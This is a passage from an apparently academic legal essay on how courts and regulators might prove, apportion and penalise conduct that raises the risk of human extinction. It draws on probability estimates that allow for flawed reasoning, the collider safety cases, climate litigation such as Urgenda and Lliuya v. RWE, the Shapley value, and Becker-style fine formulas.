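A numerical estimate is the most direct evidence that an act raised the risk. It is also easy to misread, because a scientist's calculation holds only if her reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out a formula that allows for mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

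The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a safety report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose there is also a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The true risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. For eight billion people, this raises the expected number of deaths from 8 to about 8,000.

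The chance that the scientists' work contains a serious flaw may be higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to top journals. Physicists may be more careful, but high stakes do not guarantee accuracy. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but the bomb produced 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one type of lithium.

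"Probing the Improbable" divides possible mistakes into three kinds: an inadequate theory, an inadequate model of the particular situation, and a wrong calculation. Castle Bravo was a failure of modelling, since the designers understood the physics. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on inadequate theory, because nobody then knew that radioactive decay generates heat. A reviewer who only checked the arithmetic would have missed both errors.

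The safety case for an earlier collider, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York, also had a flaw. Physicists had calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous strangelet was below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps, so even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or other visible bodies. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. Their corrected limit was less than one in a trillion per year. The flaw had not hidden a serious danger, but the laboratory had been relying on a defective argument.

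One objection to Ord and colleagues' formula is that a mistake could equally mean that the true risk is lower. It could, but when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other figure is higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two risks cancel out. The formula also applies to their own paper. Even if their correction had only a 10% chance of being right, the estimate in the example would rise to about one in ten million.

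A more serious difficulty for a court is the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails. The authors admit that this is the hardest figure to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. If a defendant's expert replaced one in 1,000 with one in a billion, the correction would disappear. The authors reason that such a low figure needs a substantial argument, which effectively puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the activity is safe. A regulator deciding whether to issue a licence could adopt that rule, but a criminal court could not convict someone for failing to justify his estimate.

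Independent safety arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of failing, and nothing that undermines one would undermine the other, the chance that both fail is one in a million. The main paper on black holes at the Large Hadron Collider layered its arguments in this way. It argued that black holes would decay, and that even if they did not, they would be unable to shed their electric charge. If both arguments failed, the survival of very dense stars still showed that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. In practice, arguments from the same field share some assumptions, so the gain is smaller than multiplying the probabilities suggests. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a later paper by Johnson, mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black hole paper, spoke of probabilities below 1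 in 10⁴⁰. A figure that small is of little use to a court, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is much larger.

### How far expert estimates diverge

Experts disagree widely about the total risk. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record of predicting world events) gave 1%. McKinnon notes that Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of the economics of climate change assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, which comes to about 9.5% over a century. These figures do not all measure the same thing, since Ord includes a collapse that leaves survivors, but the specialists and superforecasters answered the same question and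 their medians still differed sixfold.

A prosecutor has to compare the risk after the act with the baseline, the level of risk that would have existed without it. Agreement on the total risk would therefore not settle a case. If the baseline is 6% and a laboratory adds a one-in-a-million risk, no survey is precise enough to detect the difference. Evidence about the laboratory's own experiment, such as how contagious its virus is and how often its containment fails, would be much more useful.

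Rough figures are still better than none when somebody has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching. As with AI, the engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on, but managers still had to choose between launching and waiting. The paper argues that decision-makers often have to work with imprecise, contested probabilities that experts derive from qualitative judgement.

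### Shue's three conditions

A court may not need to know how large an increase in risk was. Someone who removes the batteries from every smoke alarm in a hotel has made a fatal fire more likely, and nobody has to calculate by how much. McKinnon relies on judgements of this sort. Shue, whose view she adopts, would set precise probabilities aside when a case meets three conditions:

- **Massive loss:** the possible losses are enormous.
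- **Threshold likelihood:** the losses are significantly likely, even if nobody can give a precise probability, because the mechanism that would cause them is well understood and the conditions for it are building up.
- **Non-excessive costs:** prevention does not cost too much, given the size of the possible losses and other important demands on resources.

Climate change fits the likelihood condition well. Scientists understand how greenhouse gases warm the planet and can measure them accumulating. The Dutch Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2019, when it upheld an order requiring the Netherlands to cut emissions faster. The campaign group Urgenda had relied on the rights to life and to family life in the European Convention on Human Rights. As Arvidsson recounts, the court held that a sufficiently genuine possibility of harm required precautions. But the government did not dispute that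 the threat was real, so the court did not have to resolve a scientific controversy. A risk of extinction would also be much harder to prove than a risk of dangerous climate change.

The collider fails the same condition, because nobody had established a mechanism by which it could destroy the Earth. That result seems right, but a strict reading of Shue would also exempt the technologies that people understand least. McKinnon separates environmental catastrophes, whose mechanisms are known, from technological ones involving AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology or physics experiments, for which there is far less evidence or reliable theory. A looser reading of Shue might accept a mechanism that most specialists think plausible, but defendants would then dispute what counts as plausible.

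The test works better for engineered diseases than for most new technologies. Virologists know how lethal viruses spread, and a prosecutor could show that a laboratory had made such a virus more contagious while failing to contain it properly. Virologists might still disagree about whether the virus could kill everyone rather than a very large number of people.

### Prohibited activities

If the law prohibits a list of specific activities, as it prohibits drunk driving, the scientific argument takes place when the law is drafted rather than at trial. Drafters still have to decide which activities to list, and they can use Shue's conditions or corrected probability estimates to do so.

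Drafters could also list fields of research instead of particular acts. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, whom Arvidsson discusses, tentatively proposed that Congress require a federal board to review every project in specified fields, including high-energy physics, and forbid any that created an undue risk to human survival. Going ahead without the board's approval would be an offence that is easy to prove. The rule would also cover new experiments if they fell within a listed field.

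The lawyer Lehmann wanted a stricter rule that would ban any experiment posing any risk to the Earth's existence. Such a rule is simple, and courts would not have to decide how much risk is acceptable. But as the pencil example shows, scientists cannot rule out every conceivable disaster, so the rule would either forbid every experiment or depend on somebody's unstated view of which risks are real.

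### Reviewing the safety assessment

Arvidsson wants a body to review safety assessments. This could be a court, an existing international organisation or a new agency. It would look for "deficiency factors", which are reasons to think that an assessment is less reliable than it should be. If these factors raised reasonable doubts, the project should not go ahead for the time being, but the developers could return with better work.

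He takes the categories from *The Black Hole Case*, in which Johnson suggested them as a way for judges to decide whether a claimant had raised serious questions. In the collider disputes, they would have directed a judge to problems like these:

| Category | What the reviewer looks for | Example from the colliders |
|---|---|---|
| Defective theoretical groundings | The underlying theory may be wrong or incomplete | Physicists assumed that black holes would evaporate, which no experiment had confirmed |
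| Faulty scientific work | The assessors may have made slips in data, modelling or calculation | Different versions of the Brookhaven analysis misstated the probabilities |
| Credulity and neglect | Honest people may have fallen into habits of thought or group loyalties | Assessors who expected a safe result may have searched less hard for errors |
| Bias and influence | The assessors may gain from a favourable finding | CERN's employees carried out much of the review |

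Johnson would let a judge order a halt based on one category or several together. He later added an inquiry into fraud and faked results. Arvidsson extends the method beyond temporary court orders and designs it for accidents, so it would help little against a cult that wants to cause extinction and writes no safety assessment.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from readers of Johnson's early blog posts, which Arvidsson collects. One commenter objected that a judge who openly gave up on the science would persuade nobody. Ellis similarly complained about the published article that a court's job is to find the truth. Arvidsson replies that the judge is still pursuing the truth, by a method she is competent to use. Judges already do something similar when they assess a witness's motives and consistency without having seen the events.

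Another commenter pointed out that judges have interests of their own. A judge who stopped a famous multibillion-dollar project would face ridicule if the danger proved imaginary, but one who allowed it would attract little attention. An agency with scientific staff could better explain an unpopular decision, though it might come to favour the people it regulates.

The method also needs a standard for deciding when doubts are serious enough to fail a project. Every long assessment contains some assumption that a critic can attack, and the most knowledgeable people usually have some connection with the field. If any defect were enough, no project would pass. A reviewer could ask whether a defect could plausibly change the conclusion, and whether independent experts had repeated the work. A reviewer who asked this about the Brookhaven analysis, which had 30 steps, would have seen that it needed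 a second opinion, even without spotting the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found.

AI companies' reports on the dangers of their own models raise the same issues. A company's staff design many of the tests and know the system best, but the company earns money by releasing it. Outside evaluators help only if they have enough access to test the main claims and are free to publish disagreement. A reviewer using Arvidsson's factors would want to know who selected the evaluators, what they could not examine, and whether managers changed the conclusions.

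If a company described a danger in a safety report and carried on without adequate safeguards, a prosecutor could also use the report to show that the company knew of the risk. Lawyers might then advise managers to put less in writing. A law that used safety reports in this way would therefore have to make honest reporting compulsory and penalise companies for omitting what their staff had found.

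### Standards of proof

Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which is easier to provide when the law lists prohibited acts. Laboratory records can show, for example, that the accused grew a forbidden virus. For dangerous conduct that is not on the list, a prosecutor might meet the standard by using Shue's conditions, because experts who disagree about the size of a danger can still agree that the act increased it. A disputed estimate of the risk would rarely be enough alone. A poor safety assessment would not prove the offence either, since the experiment may have been harmless, but it could support a charge of recklessness if the accused had suppressed a warning.

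Regulators do not have to prove guilt, so they can require the developer to show that a project is acceptably safe. The reliability review and a numerical estimate corrected for the chance of error suit this task. A pause to improve the assessment is easier to reconcile with scientific freedom than a ban. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights obliges its parties to respect the freedom indispensable for research, but Arvidsson would restrict that freedom where there are reasonable doubts about the safety work.

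A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not. In a case about existential risk, the claimant would have to show that the defendant had probably raised the risk, even if only by one in a million. She would not have to show that extinction was more likely than survival. If she wanted the court to halt a project, Johnson's categories could help her raise serious questions without winning an argument about physics. If she wanted the defendant to pay for the added risk, the judge would also need an estimate of its size.

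## Dividing responsibility among many contributors

A court may accept that an activity raised the risk of extinction and still not know whom to hold liable. Every country emits greenhouse gases, and several companies may be racing to build the same dangerous technology. These are diffuse risks, meaning that many actors contribute to them and nobody can trace them to one actor alone. The usual legal test for causation works badly for such risks because, depending on how the contributions combine, it may let everyone off or hold them liable for more risk in total than there is.

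### Three companies and the but-for test

Courts usually decide whether a defendant caused an injury by asking whether it would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. For example, a cyclist would not have broken her leg if a driver had not run a red light. In a case about risk, the judge would ask whether the risk would have existed without the actor in question.

Suppose that three companies, A, B and C, all go ahead with a dangerous project, and that a court has somehow established that the total risk of extinction is 10%. Any one of them would have created that whole risk alone, perhaps because the danger lies in a discovery that only one company has to make. Without A, the other two would still have created a 10% risk, so A made no difference. The same is true of B and C. The court therefore has to release all three, although there would have been no risk if they had all stopped.

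Now suppose that the risk arises only if all three companies proceed, because each makes one essential part of a weapon. Without A there would have been no risk, so the court holds A responsible for the full 10%. It holds B and C responsible for 10% each for the same reason, which brings the total to 30 percentage points, although the companies together created only 10.

Many real cases lie between these two. If three companies each independently ran a 10% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. Stopping one company would reduce it to 19%, so the but-for test would assign 8.1 percentage points to each company and leave 2.8 points unassigned.

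Courts have dealt before with harm that had more than one sufficient cause. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), a fire started by a railway merged with another of unknown origin and burned the claimant's timber, which either fire alone would have destroyed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court held the railway liable for the whole loss, because otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. The ruling ensures that somebody pays, but it does not settle how to divide the damages when everyone who started a fire is in court.

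### The Shapley value

The American mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a method of division in 1953. Imagine the companies joining the project one at a time, and note how much risk each adds when it joins. If v(S) is the risk when a group S has already joined, company A adds v(S with A) − v(S). A's Shapley value is the average of this amount over every possible order of joining. Three companies can join in six orders:

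| Order of joining | Who adds the 10 points if any one company is enough | Who adds them if all three are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | C |
| A, C, B | A | B |
| B, A, C | B | C |
| B, C, A | B | A |
| C, A, B | C | B |
| C, B, A | C | A |

In both cases each company adds 10 points in two orders and nothing in the other four. Its share is therefore 20 ÷ 6, or 3.33 points, and the three shares add up to 10.

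The method does not always divide the risk equally. If A supplies a material that nobody else can make, and either B or C could finish the weapon with it, A's share is 6.67 points and B and C get 1.67 each. Shapley proved that only his rule meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, contributors who always add the same amount get equal shares, a contributor who never adds anything gets nothing, and a contributor's share of two separate risks combined is the sum of its shares of each.

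To use the rule, a court would have to know the risk for every combination of companies, including combinations that never occurred. There are eight combinations of three companies and more than a million of 20. Experts who cannot agree on the total risk are unlikely to agree on the risk for every combination.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a contributor. If all three companies are needed and a court adds an indispensable chip supplier to the list, each company's share falls from 3.33 points to 2.5. If A and B merge instead, their combined share falls from 6.67 points to 5, although the total risk is unchanged. Fault does not affect a company's share either, so a company that hid its test results has the same share as one that published them if both added the same risk.

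An even division can also deter too little. Suppose three companies are all needed to create 10 points of risk, each expects $5 billion in profit, and the law charges $1 billion per point. Any one company could remove the whole risk by withdrawing, and the others could keep their profits. But it would give up $5 billion to avoid a charge of $3.33 billion, so it carries on. The but-for test would charge each company the full $10 billion, which is enough to make one withdraw. That may be the better rule if withdrawal is the aim, even though charging for 30 points when only 10 exist seems wrong as a way to divide the total.

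The Shapley value deters better than the but-for test when any one company is enough to create the risk. If three companies each expected only $3 billion in profit, a charge of $3.33 billion would persuade one to leave. The other two would then be charged $5 billion each, which would give them even more reason to stop. Under the but-for test, all three would have continued and paid nothing.

### Legal substitutes

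Courts and legislators have found simpler ways to divide responsibility. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on her mother's use of DES, a synthetic hormone prescribed to prevent miscarriages. About 200 companies had made the drug, and she could not tell which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the market. Any company that could not prove it had not made the DES her mother took would pay a percentage of the damages equal to its market share.

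If A, B and C had 60%, 30% and 10% of their market, this rule would assign them 6 points, 3 points and 1 point. Market share was a reasonable guide for DES because every company sold essentially the same drug. It would be a poor guide for laboratories, since a small one with bad containment may be more dangerous than a large one with good containment.

New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). It refused to release a company that could prove it had not made the claimant's pills, because it based liability on the risk each company had created for the public. That is close to a risk-based penalty, although the claimant still had to be ill before she could sue.

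Courts can also divide liability by probability without using sales figures. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the House of Lords considered workers who had inhaled asbestos under several employers and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Nobody could tell which employer's asbestos had caused it. The judges made each employer pay only for its share of the risk, which a court could estimate from the length and intensity of the exposure. But many of the employers had gone out of business, so victims would have lost the part those employers owed. Within months, Parliament replaced the ruling with joint liability for mesothelioma.

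Under joint liability, a claimant can collect the whole sum from any one wrongdoer, which must then try to recover the others' shares. This protects victims when some defendants are bankrupt. When a penalty is for risk alone, there is no victim to compensate, so this protection matters less. Joint liability would still give rich companies a reason to check on their partners, but a company might have to pay the share of a reckless rival it could not control.

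A treaty could channel all liability to one operator, as the nuclear treaties do, instead of dividing it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) lists channelling among the principles that might suit cross-border harm from AI, but explains why the operator is hard to choose. A company in Southeast Asia might build a medical chatbot on a free model from the American company Meta. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company is the more obvious defendant, and Meta's responsibility is unsettled. Cloud computing is easier because customers deal with an identifiable provider, whereas many companies can adapt the same AI model and pass on its faults or add new ones. Channelling liability to the original developer would be simple, but it would give the companies that modify the model less reason to be careful.

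### Small contributions in the climate cases

Climate cases are the best evidence of how judges treat a defendant whose contribution is tiny. In *Urgenda v Netherlands* (2019), the Dutch government argued that its emissions were minimal, that it could not solve the problem alone, and that other countries would go on emitting. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected these defences and held that the Netherlands had to do "its part".

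They gave two main reasons. First, if a court accepted the defences, any country could escape responsibility by pointing to the others or to its own small share. Second, the world can emit only a limited further amount before warming becomes dangerous, so every cut leaves more room and "no reduction is negligible". If any one of A, B and C were enough to create the danger, the first reason would still apply to them, but the second would not, because stopping one would leave the risk unchanged.

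The Dutch Supreme Court did not need to calculate the Dutch share of any damage, because Urgenda wanted an order to cut emissions, not compensation. The order required a cut of at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, the bottom of the 25% to 40% range that climate scientists had recommended for rich countries as a group. The appeal court had seen no reason to expect less of the Netherlands, which had one of the highest incomes per person in that group. The size of the Dutch "part" therefore depended on what the country could afford as well as on what it had emitted.

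A German case did involve a calculated share. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, sued the energy company RWE in 2015 because meltwater from a glacier was filling a lake above his home and might cause a flood. RWE had produced about 0.38% of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions. He asked the company to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his property, about €17,000.

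In 2016 the Regional Court of Essen dismissed the claim against RWE because it failed the but-for test of causation. According to the law firm Ashurst's summary of the ruling, the flood risk would have remained without RWE's emissions. The court added that everyone's emissions mix in the air and that even a major emitter barely changes the outcome.

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm disagreed with that reasoning in May 2025. According to Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims*, the court held that RWE's emissions were a necessary condition of the harm on the facts Lliuya alleged, even though others had contributed. The Essen judges had considered whether the flood risk would disappear without RWE. A court that instead considers whether the risk would have been as large without a given emitter will usually find that the emitter made some difference.

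German law also requires that the harm be a reasonably foreseeable result of the defendant's conduct. The Hamm judges found that a company of RWE's size could have known about the danger since the mid-1960s. They rejected RWE's argument that its 0.38% share was too small to matter, because the share should be compared with those of other emitters. By one count, RWE ranked 42nd among the world's largest. Its government permits were no defence either, since a permit does not oblige third parties to tolerate a threat to their property.

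Lliuya still lost, because the court's experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property within 30 years at 1%, which the judges considered too unlikely. His own experts wanted to multiply the figure by two to four to allow for further warming, but the court said that even then it would be below 5%. Columbia Law School notes that critics found this too strict. As with the ecocide panel's definition, a treaty on existential risk would need a lower threshold.

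The remedy Lliuya sought is a better model, because he wanted RWE to pay its share of the cost of preventing a disaster that had not happened. If every emitter paid on the same basis, the shares would add up to 100%. But he spent almost ten years in court over €17,000. Few people would do the same to recover a small share from each of hundreds of emitters, so an agency would have to collect the payments.

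Some lawyers think that no emitter's share is wrongful. Sourgens (2025), in *Climate Prevention*, compares emissions to filling a glass with a pipette. Adding the last drop is no more wrongful than adding the first, and it makes the glass overflow only because others have already filled it. He would treat the climate as a shared resource that each state has to conserve, with each contributing fairly to the cost, whether or not anyone has done wrong.

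The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court for disputes between states, dealt with this difficulty differently in its climate opinion of July 2025. It held that the wrongful act is a state's breach of its duty to protect the climate, not the emission itself. Licensing or subsidising fossil fuels without appropriate precautions may be such a breach. A state that fails to regulate private companies is responsible for that failure, so nobody has to prove that it controlled them. But a state is responsible only if it failed to exercise due diligence, meaning that it did not take the measures within its power, and the fact that harm occurred is not enough to establish this.

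A state can be responsible for a breach whether or not the breach causes harm. Causation matters only when another state claims reparation, and the claimant must then show "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage it suffered. That link is weaker for climate change than for local pollution, but a court can still establish it case by case. The Court accepted neither some governments' argument that causation was impossible to establish for climate change nor others' argument that judges should presume it. An injured state can sue one contributor without suing them all, and the Court thought it scientifically possible to work out each country's share of emissions.

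The opinion's ruling on causation is its most useful part for a law on existential risk. Suppose a state licenses a laboratory with grossly inadequate containment, but the virus never escapes. If the state had a duty to prevent that danger, it would be responsible for breaching it, and other states could demand that it stop and promise not to do it again. They could not claim compensation, because they would have suffered no damage. The opinion is advisory and concerns the environment, but it applies general rules on responsibility. In the climate context, the International Court of Justice added that any state, injured or not, can object to a breach, because the duty is owed to all.

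Courts can divide responsibility for climate change by counting tonnes of carbon dioxide, because a tonne has the same effect wherever it comes from. This method works less well for dangerous experiments and AI models, which have no comparable unit. For those risks, a rule that requires each actor to take specified precautions would be much easier to apply than one that charges each for a share of the danger.

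### From the organisation to the person

A company can pay its share of a charge, but a criminal court has to decide which people inside it are guilty. McKinnon points out that nearly every international prosecution faces this problem, and leaves open how to solve it. Prosecutors might use two well-known doctrines of international law.

Under superior responsibility, a leader is liable for crimes committed by subordinates under her effective control if she fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or report them. For civilians such as company directors, the Rome Statute requires that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This standard fits a director who ignored repeated warnings about the air filters. But superior responsibility requires an underlying crime, for civilians and military commanders alike. If the technicians reasonably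 believed that the laboratory was safe, they were not reckless, so the director is not liable as their superior. A prosecutor would have to charge her with endangering humanity through her own decisions.

Joint criminal enterprise covers people who share a criminal plan. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the doctrine in 1999 in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb who had taken part in attacks on non-Serbs. A member can be guilty of a killing that someone else carried out. In its broadest form, the doctrine also covers crimes outside the plan, if they were foreseeable and the member willingly took the risk. That could make a very large number of employees liable. Most companies doing dangerous work, however, plan to make a vaccine or a profitable product, which is not a criminal plan unless the new treaty makes it one.

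The International Criminal Court, by contrast, required each joint perpetrator to have made an essential contribution to the crime when it convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga in 2012 of using child soldiers. This brings back a form of the but-for test. If a board of seven unanimously approves a reckless experiment, no single director's vote is essential.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed shared responsibility in its 1990 leather spray case. Customers had fallen ill after using a company's spray, and its managers unanimously decided not to recall it. Each could argue that the others would have outvoted him. The court held them all responsible, because every manager had a duty to do what he could to bring about a recall. A treaty on existential risk could adopt the same rule. To avoid liability, a director would then have to show that she voted against the project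 and tried to stop it.

The people around a dangerous project would be in quite different positions:

- Researchers often know most about the danger and have the least power to stop the work. The scientist who designs a reckless experiment could be guilty as a perpetrator. A colleague who maintains the freezers would probably not be, since the Rome Statute punishes someone who aids a crime only if she acts for the purpose of facilitating it.
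- Executives and directors decide whether the project goes ahead and how much to spend on safety. They are the most natural defendants, provided the warnings reached them.
- Investors who simply hold shares control very little. One who threatens to withdraw funding unless the laboratory skips its safety tests might be guilty of inducing the crime.
- Officials who license a project are not the superiors of its staff, so superior responsibility would rarely apply. A treaty would need a separate offence for an official who knowingly approves an unacceptable danger. The Rome Statute gives no immunity for holding office, even to a head of state.

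In a large organisation, one employee may know that a filter is failing and another that the virus is lethal, while nobody knows both. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed a jury to convict the bank by adding together what different employees knew. That may be a fair way to fine an organisation, but it would be unfair to imprison a person for knowledge that was spread among her colleagues. A treaty could require every high-risk laboratory to name a senior person who must collect the safety information and sign the assessment, which would make it hard for her to claim that nobody had told her.

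### "Someone else would have done it"

A defendant may admit taking the risk but argue that a rival would have taken it anyway. Companies in a technological race can argue this with some plausibility, and so can employees whom they could replace within a week. If the defendant is right, a conviction punishes someone who made the world no more dangerous than it would otherwise have been.

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known reply. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made him worse off, given what the other did, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody harmed him. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference alone. The relevant group is the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting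 differently. If any one of the three companies is enough to create the danger, that group is all three, and each acts wrongly by being part of it.

He used another example for contributions too small to notice. A thousand torturers each press a button that slightly increases the pain of a thousand victims. No victim can feel the effect of any one button, but together the torturers cause agony. The example is a reply to emitters who say their own share is imperceptible.

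Parfit's reply works less well when the rival has not acted. In the shooting example, both people fired. If B would have built the dangerous machine only if A had refused, then A alone has built it, and there is no set of harmful acts that A and B committed together. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, may conclude that A did little wrong. Bernard Williams described a chemist who is offered a job in weapons research, which he abhors. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic candidate will take the job and work faster. Williams thought it mattered whether the chemist himself did the work, and that consequentialism leaves this out.

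Criminal law is generally consistent with Williams's view, since a hired killer cannot escape conviction by proving that a second killer was waiting. Dražen Erdemović, a soldier who helped to shoot prisoners after the fall of Srebrenica in 1995, had a much stronger excuse. He told the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that his unit would have killed him if he had refused. In 1997 the appeal judges held by three to two that duress could not excuse killing innocent people. One of the dissenters, Antonio Cassese, thought it could if the victims would have died whatever the defendant did. Erdemović eventually received a five-year sentence. A company director whose rival might have beaten her to a discovery has a far weaker excuse than his, since nobody threatened her life.

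An endangerment offence makes the argument weaker still. A drunk driver is guilty even if the road was full of other drunk drivers.

The argument is more relevant to a charge based on added risk, because added risk depends on what would have happened otherwise. If B would have made the same discovery three months later, A may have added only three months of danger. But B may have hurried because A was ahead, and A should not benefit from a race it helped to create. The Dutch appeal court in Urgenda was similarly sceptical of the government's claims about how others would respond to emissions cuts. It would not assume that other European countries would use up any emissions the Netherlands saved, and it found no evidence that companies would move abroad.

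A regulator could reasonably put the burden of proof on the company. A would have to show that B had the money, staff and permission to proceed, would have done so without A's example, and would have been at least as dangerous. Even then, the regulator should reduce the charge only if A had taken the precautions the law required. Otherwise A, B and C could each point to the other two and all pay nothing, as they did under the but-for test.

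## Setting a penalty for risk instead of harm

A court that has worked out how much extra risk a company is responsible for still has to convert that risk into a sum of money. Economists developed their standard formula for fines with theft, pollution and speeding in mind. It gives enormous sums when everyone could die. It also depends on a probability for which experts' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. A penalty for risk can also give people reasons to avoid safety tests, hide accidents or abandon useful research.

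### The standard fine

Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated offending as an economic choice. People offend if they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do with their time and money. If the authorities convict every offender, the fine should equal the harm plus the cost of catching and convicting them, so that people offend only when they gain more than everyone else loses. Becker added that the fine should be higher if some offenders escape. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, give the exact adjustment, which is to divide the harm by the chance of catching the offender. For an act that only might cause harm, the loss is multiplied by its probability. Leaving out enforcement costs, which are trivial on this scale, the fine for adding to a risk is:

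fine = added probability × size of the loss ÷ chance of catching the offender

Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the choice between punishing risk and punishing harm with a substandard chemical tank that has a 10% chance of rupturing and causing $10 million of damage. A regulator could charge the owner $10 million after a spill or $1 million for using the tank at all. The expected charge is $1 million either way, but the owner is more likely to be able to afford the second. However, actual damage is often easier to measure than expected damage. If the harm is extinction, a regulator can only charge for the risk.

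A regulator needs a value for a life to put a figure on the loss. American agencies derive one from what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. Extinction Bounties, a website that proposes heavy fines for work that endangers humanity, lists values of $12.5 million from the Federal Emergency Management Agency and $13.7 million from the Department of Transportation, and uses $10 million as a round number. At that value, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion. An act that raises the chance of extinction by one in a million therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion, or $10 for each person alive. The fine would equal that cost if the authorities caught every offender, and would double to $160 billion if they caught half.

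| Added chance of extinction | Fine if every offender is caught | Fine if half are caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | $0.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $160 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $8 trillion | $16 trillion |
| 1 in 100 | $800 trillion | $1.6 quadrillion |

The table also shows that the fine depends heavily on the probability. If the true figure is one in a million and an expert is wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, the $80 billion fine becomes $0.8 billion or $8 trillion. The other inputs matter much less. Using the Department of Transportation's value of a life would raise the fine by only 37%. The parties to a treaty might well choose a lower value, since the American figures reflect American incomes and most people in the world could not pay as much for their safety.

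### Counting future people

Extinction Bounties uses the same method with a population of 8.2 billion and gets $82 billion for a one-in-a-million risk, before dividing by the chance of catching the offender. The paper calls this a lower bound because the figure leaves out future generations.

Including future people could raise the fine slightly or enormously, depending mostly on how quickly the law discounts later lives. Suppose 100 million people would be born every year while humanity lasted. If each year's births count for 3% less than the previous year's, all future births together are worth about 3.3 billion present lives, and the fine rises from $80 billion to about $113 billion. If the discount is only 0.1% a year, the annual chance of extinction that Stern's climate review assumed, they are worth 100 billion present lives and the fine is about $1.1 trillion. With no discount and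 another million years of human history, the fine reaches $1 quadrillion. Someone who thinks people lose nothing by never being born would leave it at $80 billion.

How much future lives count makes little practical difference to the fine for a one-in-a-million risk, because very few companies could pay even the $80 billion owed if only present people count. It matters more for smaller risks. The fine for a one-in-a-billion risk is $80 million if only present people count, and about $1.1 billion if future lives also count, discounted by 0.1% a year.

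### Fines based on the offender's gain

Extinction Bounties concedes that its figures are far too large to impose on people or even whole companies, but argues that much smaller fines would be enough. A talented young researcher with many other careers open to her would not choose one in which she had to pay $1 million every time someone caught her. To stop a rich backer from treating the fine as a running cost, Extinction Bounties proposes allowing a new fine for each day the work continues.

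Friedman (1981), an article on whether rich offenders should pay higher fines, distinguishes penalties based on the damage to the victim from penalties based on the benefit to the criminal. If a company expects a $5 billion profit and has a 50% chance of being caught, any fine above $10 billion should deter it, even if the formula based on harm gives $160 billion. A court can also estimate profits much more reliably than the probability of extinction.

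A fine based on gain has the drawback of requiring somebody to decide beforehand that the work should not happen. A fine based on harm lets a project continue if it is worth more than the danger it creates. A fine just above the expected profit stops good and bad projects alike, so it suits a prohibited activity better than an ordinary experiment with a small remaining risk. It may also fail to deter a scientist who mainly wants to make a discovery.

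Some people object to either kind of fine because it lets the rich buy permission to do wrong. Becker replied that every punishment is a price, and that prison sets the price in time instead of money. But he accepted that fines are not enough when the harm exceeds what the offender can pay, and would then add prison or some other punishment. Nearly every serious existential risk threatens more harm than the offender could pay for.

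### Choosing not to know

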